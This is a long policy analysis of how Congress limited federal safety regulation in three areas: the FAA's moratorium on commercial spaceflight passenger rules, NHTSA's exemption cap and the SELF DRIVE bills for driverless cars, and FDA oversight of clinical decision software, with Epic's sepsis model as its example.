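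Passenger safety rules would take years to come into force after the moratorium ended. The FAA said in 2024 that if Congress let the moratorium end in January 2025, final rules would take effect around April 2028. If the agency needs as long after the new date, the first rules will take effect in the spring of 2031, more than 26 years after the 2004 act. Companies would have years of warning and a chance to comment on drafts. But Congress has to end the moratorium several years before it wants any rules, so waiting until the industry is clearly mature is risky.

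In April 2025 an FAA committee set up to advise on future rules largely agreed with the companies. It found no "urgent need for a new safety framework" because the industry was still at an early stage. An FAA official and an industry representative led the committee, whose members included companies, trainers, medical researchers and safety experts. The companies knew the vehicles best, but they would also have to pay to comply with any new rules, so the committee's advice was less independent than RAND's.

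### Did the learning period produce learning?

Companies have learned from flying. All seven companies GAO interviewed said they did more to protect passengers than the FAA required, or planned to. Most gave extra training, one had built a backup for the system that returns its capsule to the ground, and another watched passengers on cabin cameras to spot hazards such as sharp edges that could catch clothing. One company explained that deaths on a single flight could hurt the whole space tourism industry.

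The companies have shared much less of this learning, which a new entrant or a regulator would need. In 2016 the standards organization ASTM International set up a committee to write voluntary standards for commercial spaceflight. By September 2023 it had published one standard specifically about protecting the people aboard, on how suborbital vehicles should handle failures. It published three more that October and November, just after the moratorium had been due to end. The approaching deadline may have sped up the work, but committees take a long time to draft standards, so the timing could be a coincidence.

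The FAA doesn't know how many companies follow the published standards, and COMSTAC judged that few did. According to SpaceNews, RAND found that companies had not adopted the standards in a verifiable way. RAND also found no sign that the moratorium itself had helped to produce standards or readiness for regulation.

The 2025 committee replied that the pace of work on standards might match the industry's "minimal growth". That phrase fairly describes the years before 2021, but GAO counted 12 commercial operations with people aboard in 2023, up from one in 2020.

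Companies also blamed the FAA for the slow progress, because its staff seldom came to the standards meetings and contributed little. The agency admitted it was short-staffed. Between 2010 and 2021, a research center it funded spent about $2.1 million of its $14.2 million on human spaceflight safety, and the FAA stopped funding the center in 2022. Congress had given the industry time to learn but provided little money for the FAA to learn during the same period.

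### The FAA's staff and its lost advisers

In September 2023, about 80 people at the FAA evaluated licenses and inspected launches. Sixteen of them worked on flights with people aboard, and eight of those had previous experience in human spaceflight safety. The agency advertised ten more jobs in the field. By February 2024 it had filled five, and it couldn't find enough good candidates for four others. Training a new employee to evaluate these flights can take two years, and private companies compete for the same people.

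Critics of regulation cite the staff shortage as a reason to extend the moratorium, and Gerstenmaier described the agency as "overwhelmed" by its existing work on launches. But the moratorium helped cause the shortage, and extending it makes it harder for the FAA to prepare to regulate. FAA officials told GAO that they can't hire people for duties the agency has no legal power to carry out, and that they give priority to work within its current authority. This is partly why the FAA took nine years to update its voluntary safety guidance for companies.

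The FAA has since lost much of its outside advice. It terminated COMSTAC in 2025, and the committee on future rules disbanded after submitting its report. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) notes that the agency now has no formal body for industry advice, although the committee recommended a permanent one. The head of the FAA's space office also decided to leave in 2025, and industry officials worried that losing senior staff would worsen its problems. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* announced a hiring push, but its stated purpose was to speed up launch licenses.

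### Who decides that an industry is ready?

Congress never defined readiness, but it asked the FAA for ways to measure it. In 2017 the agency listed indicators under three headings: the industry's maturity, its progress on its own safety system, and the government's preparedness. The indicators included how many companies fly people, whether insurers will cover the flights, and how much companies share safety data and agree on standards.

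None of these indicators had a threshold. Nearly all begin with "the extent to which", so readers can disagree about whether four published standards count as progress or failure. The FAA said it wanted to give Congress "maximum flexibility", but in 2023 it declared the industry ready on the basis of these indicators, and COMSTAC could reasonably ask how it had reached that conclusion. RAND thought the indicators were too vague for a scientifically valid assessment, and the 2025 committee wanted a new list.

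One indicator of the government's readiness to regulate was the status of the learning period itself. By that measure, the FAA cannot be fully ready until the moratorium ends, so its readiness is a poor test of whether to end it.

Without agreed measures of when the industry is ready for safety rules, the decision goes to whoever can persuade Congress. The companies have most of the technical knowledge and the most to lose from new rules, while future passengers are few and have no organization of their own. The companies may be right that it is too early for rules, but nobody can prove them wrong because they have never committed to a test of when the industry would be ready.

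Some people in the debate would skip the question of readiness and have the FAA estimate the costs and benefits of each rule it proposes, as it would normally have to do for a major rule. This would be more useful than a single judgment about the whole industry, since a rule on fire extinguishers may be worthwhile years before one on engine design. But the estimates would be rough, because a rule's benefit depends on how many deaths it would prevent, which can't be determined from the flight record.

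Congress could also tie the end of the moratorium to a flight count, letting the FAA propose rules once companies had made, for example, 100 flights with people aboard, or on a fixed date if that came first. It could let the FAA regulate a subject sooner if the industry had not published a standard on it by a set deadline. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, as the original eight years were, but companies and the FAA would know what to prepare for.

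If the moratorium is still in place when a passenger dies, the FAA could use its existing power to restrict whatever caused the accident, and Congress would probably come under pressure to do much more. Some opponents of the moratorium argue that it would be better to write the rules slowly before an accident, while companies can still influence them, than quickly after one. In aviation, the FAA once had a duty to promote airlines as well as regulate them, and Congress removed the duty to promote them in 1996, after a high-profile crash. The agency still has both duties for commercial spaceflight.

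## Self-driving cars and the limit on exemptions

The spaceflight moratorium stops the FAA from writing passenger safety rules, whereas the fight over self-driving cars concerns rules that already exist. Federal standards assume a human driver, so a company that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel or pedals normally needs an exemption from NHTSA, the agency whose seat belt interlock Congress outlawed in 1974. By statute, NHTSA can exempt at most 2,500 vehicles a year from each manufacturer. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried and failed to raise that cap since 2017, which makes the case a good example of what a safety agency does when Congress doesn't override it.

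### Standards written for human drivers

American carmakers don't need approval to sell a new model. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each company certifies that its own cars meet them. The agency tests a sample of cars already on sale and can order a recall if it finds a violation or a dangerous defect.

The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) describes them as designed mainly around human-driven vehicles. None of the standards tests how well software drives.

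Engineers rank automation on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. In a Level 2 car, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver keeps watch. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when it reaches its limits. A Level 4 car needs no human within a set area or set conditions. Robotaxis are Level 4.

A Level 4 car with ordinary controls can meet every federal standard. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, adds sensors and computers to cars that still have a steering wheel and pedals, so it has not needed an exemption. A company that removes the controls does need one, because the standards require features such as a brake that a person can work by hand or foot. But federal law lets the maker decide whether unproven driving software is ready for the road, and regulators intervene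 only after something goes wrong.

### Applying for an exemption

Lawyers call the main route a Part 555 exemption, after the part of the federal regulations that governs it. An application goes through these steps:

1. The company files a petition that lists every standard the vehicle would not meet and describes how the vehicle differs from one that complies.
2. It chooses a legal ground. A maker of self-driving cars will usually argue that the vehicle's overall safety is at least equal to that of vehicles that comply, or that it is testing a new safety feature at least as protective as the standard.
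3. It supplies test results and analysis to support that claim, and explains why the exemption would serve the public interest.
4. NHTSA publishes the petition and invites comments.
5. The agency grants or refuses the exemption and can attach conditions, such as extra reporting. On these grounds an exemption lasts up to two years, and the company may apply to renew it.

The equivalent safety test is easy to pass when the missing part served only a driver. In 2020, for example, NHTSA exempted a small delivery vehicle made by Nuro from rules on mirrors and windshields. The vehicle carried no people, so nobody inside needed them.

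An exemption for the brake pedal is harder to justify, because the pedal also lets a person stop the car when everything else has failed. The company has to show that its software and backup systems are as good a safeguard, but the Congressional Research Service found that developers and researchers had no agreed method for assessing the safety of automated vehicles.

NHTSA also used to take years to process exemption petitions. General Motors asked in January 2018 for permission to build a car without a steering wheel. The agency took 14 months to invite comments and had still not ruled when the company withdrew the petition in 2020. GM tried again in 2022 with a shuttle called the Origin, and had no answer when it shelved the vehicle in 2024.

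### Attempts to raise the cap

Congress first loosened federal rules for self-driving cars in a highway law of December 2015. The law let carmakers test vehicles that did not meet federal safety standards on public roads, in any number and without an exemption, if they agreed never to sell them. It covered only companies already selling certified cars in the United States, so it helped GM and Ford but not newcomers such as Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo.

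In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. It would have let each maker sell up to 25,000 exempted vehicles in the first year and up to 100,000 by the third. A Senate committee approved a companion bill with lower limits, but several Democratic senators held it up because they thought its safety provisions were too weak. Trial lawyers objected that companies could force injured passengers into private arbitration. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended.

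Senators John Thune and Gary Peters revived the Senate's figures in 2021, in an amendment that would have set the cap at 15,000 at first and raised it to 80,000 within three years. Unions and trial lawyers opposed the amendment, and it did not become law.

### Which bill raises the cap to 90,000?

House Republicans introduced two bills on February 5, 2026, only one of which would raise the cap. Section 8 of Representative Brett Guthrie's *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7389), as introduced, would raise it to 90,000. Representative Bob Latta's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), which reuses the name of the 2017 bill, would leave it unchanged. Accounts differ on which bill contains the increase, so this description relies on the bill texts.

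Section 8 would also have let exemptions last up to five years, so one maker could have sold 450,000 vehicles under a single exemption, compared with 5,000 now. NHTSA would have had one year to decide on a complete application. If it missed the deadline, the application would have counted as approved. The agency went well over a year without deciding either GM petition, so under this clause a company could have won an exemption because officials were short of staff.

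None of this survived in committee. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the rewritten text dated May 19, lists no section on exemptions in its table of contents. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill two days later (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026) by a vote of 48 to 1 (Fleet Maintenance, *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*). Leaving out the disputed provisions on self-driving cars probably made that margin possible. The law firm Covington (2026) still listed the one-year deadline among the bill's contents that summer, but that description matches only the February version.

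The SELF DRIVE Act passed more narrowly, 12 to 11 on party lines, on February 10. The vote took place in the subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade, as Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) reports, though some outlets attributed it to the full committee. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as a co-sponsor and voted no, but still expected a bipartisan law eventually, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported.

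| Year | Proposal | Exempted vehicles per maker per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Highway law | No limit, for testing only | Enacted |
| 2017 | House SELF DRIVE Act | 25,000 rising to 100,000 | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
| 2017 | Senate companion bill | 15,000 rising to 80,000 | Passed committee only |
| 2021 | Thune–Peters amendment | 15,000 rising to 80,000 | Not enacted |
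| 2026 | H.R. 7389, February text | 90,000 | Committee removed the section |
| 2026 | H.R. 7390, SELF DRIVE Act | 2,500 (unchanged) | Passed subcommittee, 12–11 |

Supporters hope to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to the next big road funding bill. That bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, passed the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee on May 22 by 62 votes to 2. It already contains a framework for driverless trucks, which Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) explain in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Despite the title, only the committee had voted, not the full House. In June, Peters, Fischer and Little reported no consensus on the SELF DRIVE Act.

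Congress then ran out of time to replace the road law before it expired, so it extended existing programs to December 11, 2026 (AASHTO Journal, *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov't Funding*, 2026). Democrats won the House in November. Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the transportation committee, said he would not start the road bill from scratch (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026). That improves the prospects of the truck provisions. The car provisions would need substantial changes to pass in the new Congress because they belong to a different committee, whose Democrats voted against them in February.

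### What the SELF DRIVE Act would change

The bill would keep the cap but make it matter much less. If a car without a human driver gave passengers a way to order it to stop safely and let them out, no federal standard could require controls or equipment meant only for a driver. The company could then leave out the steering wheel without an exemption, so the cap would not apply to that choice.

In return, every maker of a self-driving system would have to write a safety case before selling the system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The maker would describe the hardware and software, the roads and weather the system can handle, the hazards it analyzed, and the thresholds it used to judge its test results. It would also have to explain how the car responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, and how it obeys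 local traffic law.

Under the bill, the maker would decide for itself that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", and would hand over its safety case if NHTSA asked. No one at the agency would have to read the safety case before the cars go on sale. The bill extends self-certification to software, which is an improvement on having no requirement. The truck provisions in the road funding bill set a clearer test, because a maker would have to show that its truck drives at least as safely as a human-driven one.

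The bill also has a strong preemption clause. No state could ban the sale of a maker's self-driving vehicles, in whole or in part, if the maker had a safety case. States would keep their traffic laws, vehicle registration, insurance rules and general consumer protection laws, and injured people could still sue. States could no longer require makers to report crashes to them, but state regulators would get access to a new national database.

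The bill would weaken crash data by giving companies more time to report crashes, but improve it by requiring them to report mileage. Under an order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and loosened in 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days. The bill would replace that order for self-driving cars and allow 30 days after a crash or 10 days after the maker learns of it, whichever is later. Companies would also have to report every quarter how many miles their cars had driven, until five years after NHTSA issues the final rule. No federal rule now requires mileage reports, and without mileage, outsiders can count a company's crashes but cannot work out a crash rate.

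In January 2026, before the sponsors introduced the bills, Brooks (2026) testified for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, on the draft proposals. He agreed that some would make cars safer but called others "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would weaken NHTSA's powers and eliminate state and local laws protecting road users. Smart Cities Dive also reported concern about preemption and insufficient data.

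Supporters reply that there are no national rules for these vehicles and that states are writing conflicting ones. Latta presented the bill as a way to settle open questions of public safety, Briceno reports in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (2026). Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee, told Bloomberg Government that self-driving cars could save lives by reducing human error (*House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026).

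Brooks's charge about consumer laws is too broad, because the bill as introduced expressly preserves general consumer laws. His worry about state power is better founded, because states would give up the right to keep a maker's cars off the market in exchange for a safety case that perhaps no official had read. A reasonable compromise would let preemption begin only after NHTSA had reviewed the safety case, though the agency would need many more engineers to do that quickly.

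### What NHTSA did without a new law

In June 2025 NHTSA promised to decide exemption petitions in months instead of years. It had also opened a separate exemption program, previously limited to imported vehicles, to American-built ones. Companies in that program may demonstrate their cars on public roads but may not charge for rides.

Amazon's Zoox was the first American company to use it. Zoox builds a robotaxi with two facing benches and no manual controls. In September 2025 the company also petitioned for a Part 555 exemption from parts of eight standards so that it could charge passengers. NHTSA invited comments in March 2026 and received more than a hundred. Covington reports that Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability groups supported the petition, while labor unions were among the critics.

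On July 30, ten months after the petition, NHTSA let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) calls this the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, which is right if Nuro's delivery vehicle, exempted earlier, doesn't count as a car. The conditions are meant to evolve "as Zoox's technology advances", so the agency can tighten or relax them as results come in.

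The same day, the agency announced a simpler application process and let companies use an exemption for vehicles they had built before the exemption took effect. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) also describes a $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate to develop a national performance standard for automated driving.

NHTSA cannot raise the cap, but it can rewrite its standards so that fewer vehicles need an exemption. In the first half of 2026 it issued four proposals that would relax five standards for cars without manual controls. These cars would no longer have to display the gear position or have windshield wipers and defrosters. Because they have no driver's side, their tire information label could go elsewhere. The June 26 proposal would drop the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control, but the car would still have to stop within the same distance.

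NHTSA noted that whether the software brakes at the right moment is a separate question. All four proposals would likewise remove obstacles to the hardware without testing how the software drives. They cover fewer standards than Zoox's petition did, so a manufacturer might still need an exemption from the rest.

Driverless trucks faced a different obstacle because federal rules require the driver of a truck stopped on the roadside to put out warning devices, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration for an exemption and sued when the agency refused. It dropped the suit in October 2025. In January 2026 the agency granted a temporary waiver that other companies could also use, and in October 2026 it issued an exemption for driverless trucks. The 2,500 cap does not apply to these rules, which govern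 how companies operate trucks rather than how manufacturers build them.

The agencies therefore delivered much of what the bills promised, and faster than Congress did. But a later administration can reverse an agency's choices, and the cap remains. In July Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps" and to grant power to preempt state laws under a voluntary pilot program. So the agency's leaders and the sponsors of a higher limit agree on the cap. Raising it would give NHTSA more discretion, unlike the 1974 act, which took discretion away.

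### The Cybercab inquiry

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, began carrying people in Austin in 2026. In September NHTSA opened an inquiry because Tesla had not sought an exemption. In Techdirt, Bode (2026), a critic of Tesla, quotes former acting NHTSA head Ann Carlson, who took the inquiry as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla".

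This dispute is possible because manufacturers certify their own cars. A company needs an exemption only if its car fails a standard, and the company is the first to decide whether it does. If Tesla maintains that the Cybercab complies, NHTSA has to prove otherwise, standard by standard, while the cars are already on the road.

The outcome of the inquiry could also weaken the exemption process. Zoox waited ten months for its exemption and accepted conditions and a cap. If Tesla gets the same access without applying, other companies will have little reason to apply.

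### What the crash records show

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They used police reports and state mileage figures to compare these cars with human drivers of similar vehicles on the same kinds of roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, hit and injured 92 percent fewer pedestrians, and had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, though that last figure rests on a handful of events.

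Kusano and several co-authors work for Waymo, and the company supplied the mileage. The crash reports were ones that federal law required it to file, so it could not simply leave out the bad ones without breaking the law. A separate comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims, which depend less on what the company chooses to report:

| Fleet | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result |
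|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to January 2025 | 56.7 million | Human drivers, same cities and road types | 85% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
| Waymo, to July 2024 | 25.3 million | Insured human drivers in the same areas | 92% fewer injury claims |
| Cruise, to 2023 | 1 million | Human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco | 65% fewer crashes |

The Waymo results agree closely, and the effects are too large to be explained by small differences between the groups. The data come mostly from city streets, since Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. They also provide little evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have been expected to cause less than one death in 56.7 million miles.

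The figure for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how little a short record can prove. Cruise published it in September 2023. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. California's motor vehicle department learned of it from another government agency and suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

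The case is a strong argument against the preemption clause in the SELF DRIVE Act. California acted within about three weeks through its permit system, and NHTSA has no such system. The bill preserves state traffic laws but does not mention operating permits, so a company with a safety case could argue that suspending its permit amounted to a partial ban. The lie came to light because more than one agency was asking for information.

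### School buses and dead traffic lights

Waymo's cars have a low injury rate, but they have repeatedly made mistakes that human drivers seldom make. In the fall of 2025, the Austin school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, including some after the company had updated its software to prevent this. No child was hurt in these incidents, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

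A power cut on December 20, 2025, put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many paused to request confirmation from the company's remote staff. The requests piled up and the cars blocked streets. After further traffic jams on July 4, the city took its complaints to the federal government, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

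A Waymo car tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way in March 2026. Another Waymo drove into flood water in April, and the company recalled about 3,500 vehicles (ABC13 Houston, *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

Injury statistics miss much of this harm, because a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may cause a death without touching anyone. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, including cars that drove into active emergency scenes. The letter set no standard, but a week later Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road.

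Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would go further by requiring companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and clear their cars out of a closed area within two minutes of being notified. It would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how the cars behave around emergency crews.

A fault in shared software can affect every car in a fleet at once, as it did in the blackout, but a correction can reach every car just as quickly, which is impossible with human drivers. Recalls suit this kind of problem fairly well, but they come only after the cars have made the mistake on public roads.

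### What the record says about the cap

Waymo's cars meet the existing standards and need no exemptions, so their safety record does not settle whether Congress should raise the cap. The record shows that one company's software drives much more safely than people do in certain cities. A car with no brake pedal and with seats that face each other could still be less safe in a crash or a breakdown, and another company's software could be worse, even in cars with steering wheels, such as Cruise's.

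The cap also hasn't held back the industry much so far. Waymo's April recall covered about 3,500 vehicles, fewer than the 5,000 that Zoox is allowed to deploy over two years. The cap matters more to companies planning mass production. Zoox says its California factory could eventually build 10,000 robotaxis a year, and few investors will fund a factory if the company can legally sell only a quarter of its output.

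The present limit is a sensible size for an experiment. Crashes kill about 1.2 Americans per 100 million miles driven. By the rule used above for spaceflight, a fleet must drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no deadlier than average. Suppose a company builds its 5,000 exempted cars at an even pace over two years, and each drives 50,000 miles a year. After two years, the cars will have been in service for an average of one year, and the fleet will have driven 250 million miles.

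Under a cap of 90,000 cars a year, one year's production would drive 4.5 billion miles annually. Average human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance. If the cars were 50 percent more dangerous, they would kill 27 more people a year. If they cut deaths by the 85 percent that Kusano found for serious crashes, they would save about 46. A high cap therefore increases both the possible harm and the possible benefit, and the case for it depends on what regulators already know about the vehicle.

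Congress could let the cap rise in steps, as the 2017 House bill proposed, but tie each step to miles driven and injuries instead of the calendar. A maker would start at 2,500 vehicles and qualify for a higher limit by showing that its cars injured fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same roads. The quarterly reports in the SELF DRIVE Act would supply the mileage figures, and crash reports would supply the injury counts.

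## Medical software that Congress removed from the FDA's authority

NHTSA kept its authority over self-driving cars while Congress debated the cap on them. Congress had already gone further with medical software. In December 2016, section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. This removed them from the FDA's authority with no cap, application requirement or end date. Some AI tools now common in American hospitals are close to the boundary between the excluded software and the software the FDA still regulates.

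### What the FDA regulated and what Congress took away

American law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whether it is a scalpel or a computer program. Before selling a medium-risk device, the maker normally has to show the FDA that it is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. High-risk devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials. Makers must also report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices. None of these requirements apply to software that isn't a device.

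Shortly before the act passed, Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs* reported that industry lobbyists were "delighted" that lawmakers were getting around the agency. FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) lists the five purposes that the act excludes:

- running a health care facility, for example billing and scheduling
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, without any claim about a disease
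- keeping electronic patient records that do the job of a paper chart
- storing, transferring or displaying test results without interpreting them
- giving certain kinds of advice to health professionals

*The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) points out that some of this software was arguably never under the FDA's authority, because it didn't fit the definition of a device or because the First Amendment limits the regulation of software. The main dispute is over the last item, which the industry calls clinical decision support.

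The FDA can regain authority over a software function if the government, after notice and a comment period, finds that the function is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". Congress never removed the highest-risk functions from the agency's authority.

### The four conditions for software that advises clinicians

Software that advises clinicians escapes FDA review only if it meets all four of these conditions:

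| Condition | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The software does not process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment |
| Information | It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines |
| Advice | It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient |
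| Independent review | It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on it |

The independent-review condition matters most because it replaces the agency's check with a human one. An industry lawyer quoted in Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* called it a "common-sense notion" that a physician can double-check a recommendation if the underlying information is available. But the legal test is what the maker intends, and a tired doctor may accept every suggestion unread. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software*, an early legal analysis, noted that the standard for deciding whether a professional could review the basis of a recommendation was unknown.

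The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that makers explain in plain language which inputs the software uses, how they developed and tested the algorithm and on which patients, and what information about the current patient is missing. In one of its examples, a company trains a program on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The program is still a device because the doctor can't see which variables led to the suggestion or whether the test data were separate from the training data.

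### A sepsis alert, condition by condition

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Suppose a hospital's record system uses a statistical model to calculate every patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes, based on age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and medication. When the score passes a threshold, the system alerts a nurse.

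Exempt software may use medical information, such as a single potassium result or blood pressure reading, but not a pattern, which repeated measurements can form. The FDA treats hourly pulse and blood oxygen readings as a pattern but generally not routine vital signs taken at separate visits, and it acknowledges a continuum between the two. The same software might therefore qualify for the exemption on a quiet ward but not in intensive care, where readings are more frequent.

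**Information.** The alert probably passes, provided that medicine already accepts the relevance of everything the model uses.

**Advice.** A risk score does not dictate treatment. The FDA tolerates software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The agency also treats an alarm that names a life-threatening condition as a specific diagnosis, which goes beyond advice.

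To be exempt, software must let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations. A maker could show doctors the weights of a simple formula, but a model that combines many decision trees is much harder to follow. The FDA also says that tools for urgent decisions cannot meet this requirement, because the user is unlikely to have time to check how the software reached its recommendation.

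The guidance lists sepsis alarms as devices, so the alert in this example needs FDA review. The answer is less clear if the hospital shows the same score as a column in a patient list, with no alarm, to help doctors plan their rounds. A maker could also dispute the claim about time, because a doctor can read a chart in much less time than the warning typically provides. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Epic's model and found that the score typically crossed the threshold between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the hospital system.

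The FDA would reply that people in a hurry rely too much on automated suggestions, a tendency called automation bias. That is plausible, but the guidance supports it with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The statute doesn't mention urgency.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model much like the one described above, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review. The agency had not yet decided how to interpret the four conditions.

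*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) was the first large outside test of the model. It covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. But it did catch 183 septic patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, about 7 percent of the cases.

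Researchers usually summarize a model's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

The gap came mostly from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore partly predicting what doctors had already noticed. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients.

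Later tests mostly supported Michigan's findings. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found a score of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, which are the hospitals that most need a good one (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). By contrast, Epic's tool for detecting deteriorating patients performed about as well as the company had reported.

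Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. Two large evaluations appeared in 2026:

| Evaluation | Version | Hospital visits or stays | Accuracy (0.5 = chance) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 1 | Three sites | 0.76–0.83 | Not given |
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Patel and colleagues, pooled | 1 | 922,754 | 0.65 | Not pooled |
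| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, same patients | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 2 | 198,494 | 0.85–0.94 | 11% |

The last column depends on where each team set the threshold. The Michigan alert caught a third of cases, and Wong and colleagues chose a threshold that caught 60 percent. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reported one that caught 82 percent.

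The second version is clearly better than the first, which it beat at all four of Wong's health systems, but its headline figures overstate its accuracy. Two-thirds of the visits in the Dutta study were emergency room patients who went home the same day, and they are easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency room, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The second version also can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong's team left out patients who became septic before then. At Michigan, those patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases, so an alert that caught 60 percent of the rest caught only about 42 percent of all cases.

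Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts saved lives. Dutta and colleagues ran the model without showing its scores to clinicians, and Wong's study wasn't designed to measure deaths.

An FDA review would probably have caught the first version's main flaw, because reviewers routinely ask how a maker defined the disease and where it tested the product. Without that review, university researchers still found the flaw within three years, and Epic replaced the model a year later. But no one made hospitals switch. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one. A poor alert does less damage than a poor drug because doctors still examine patients, but it takes time and attention that other patients need.

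### The agency changes its reading

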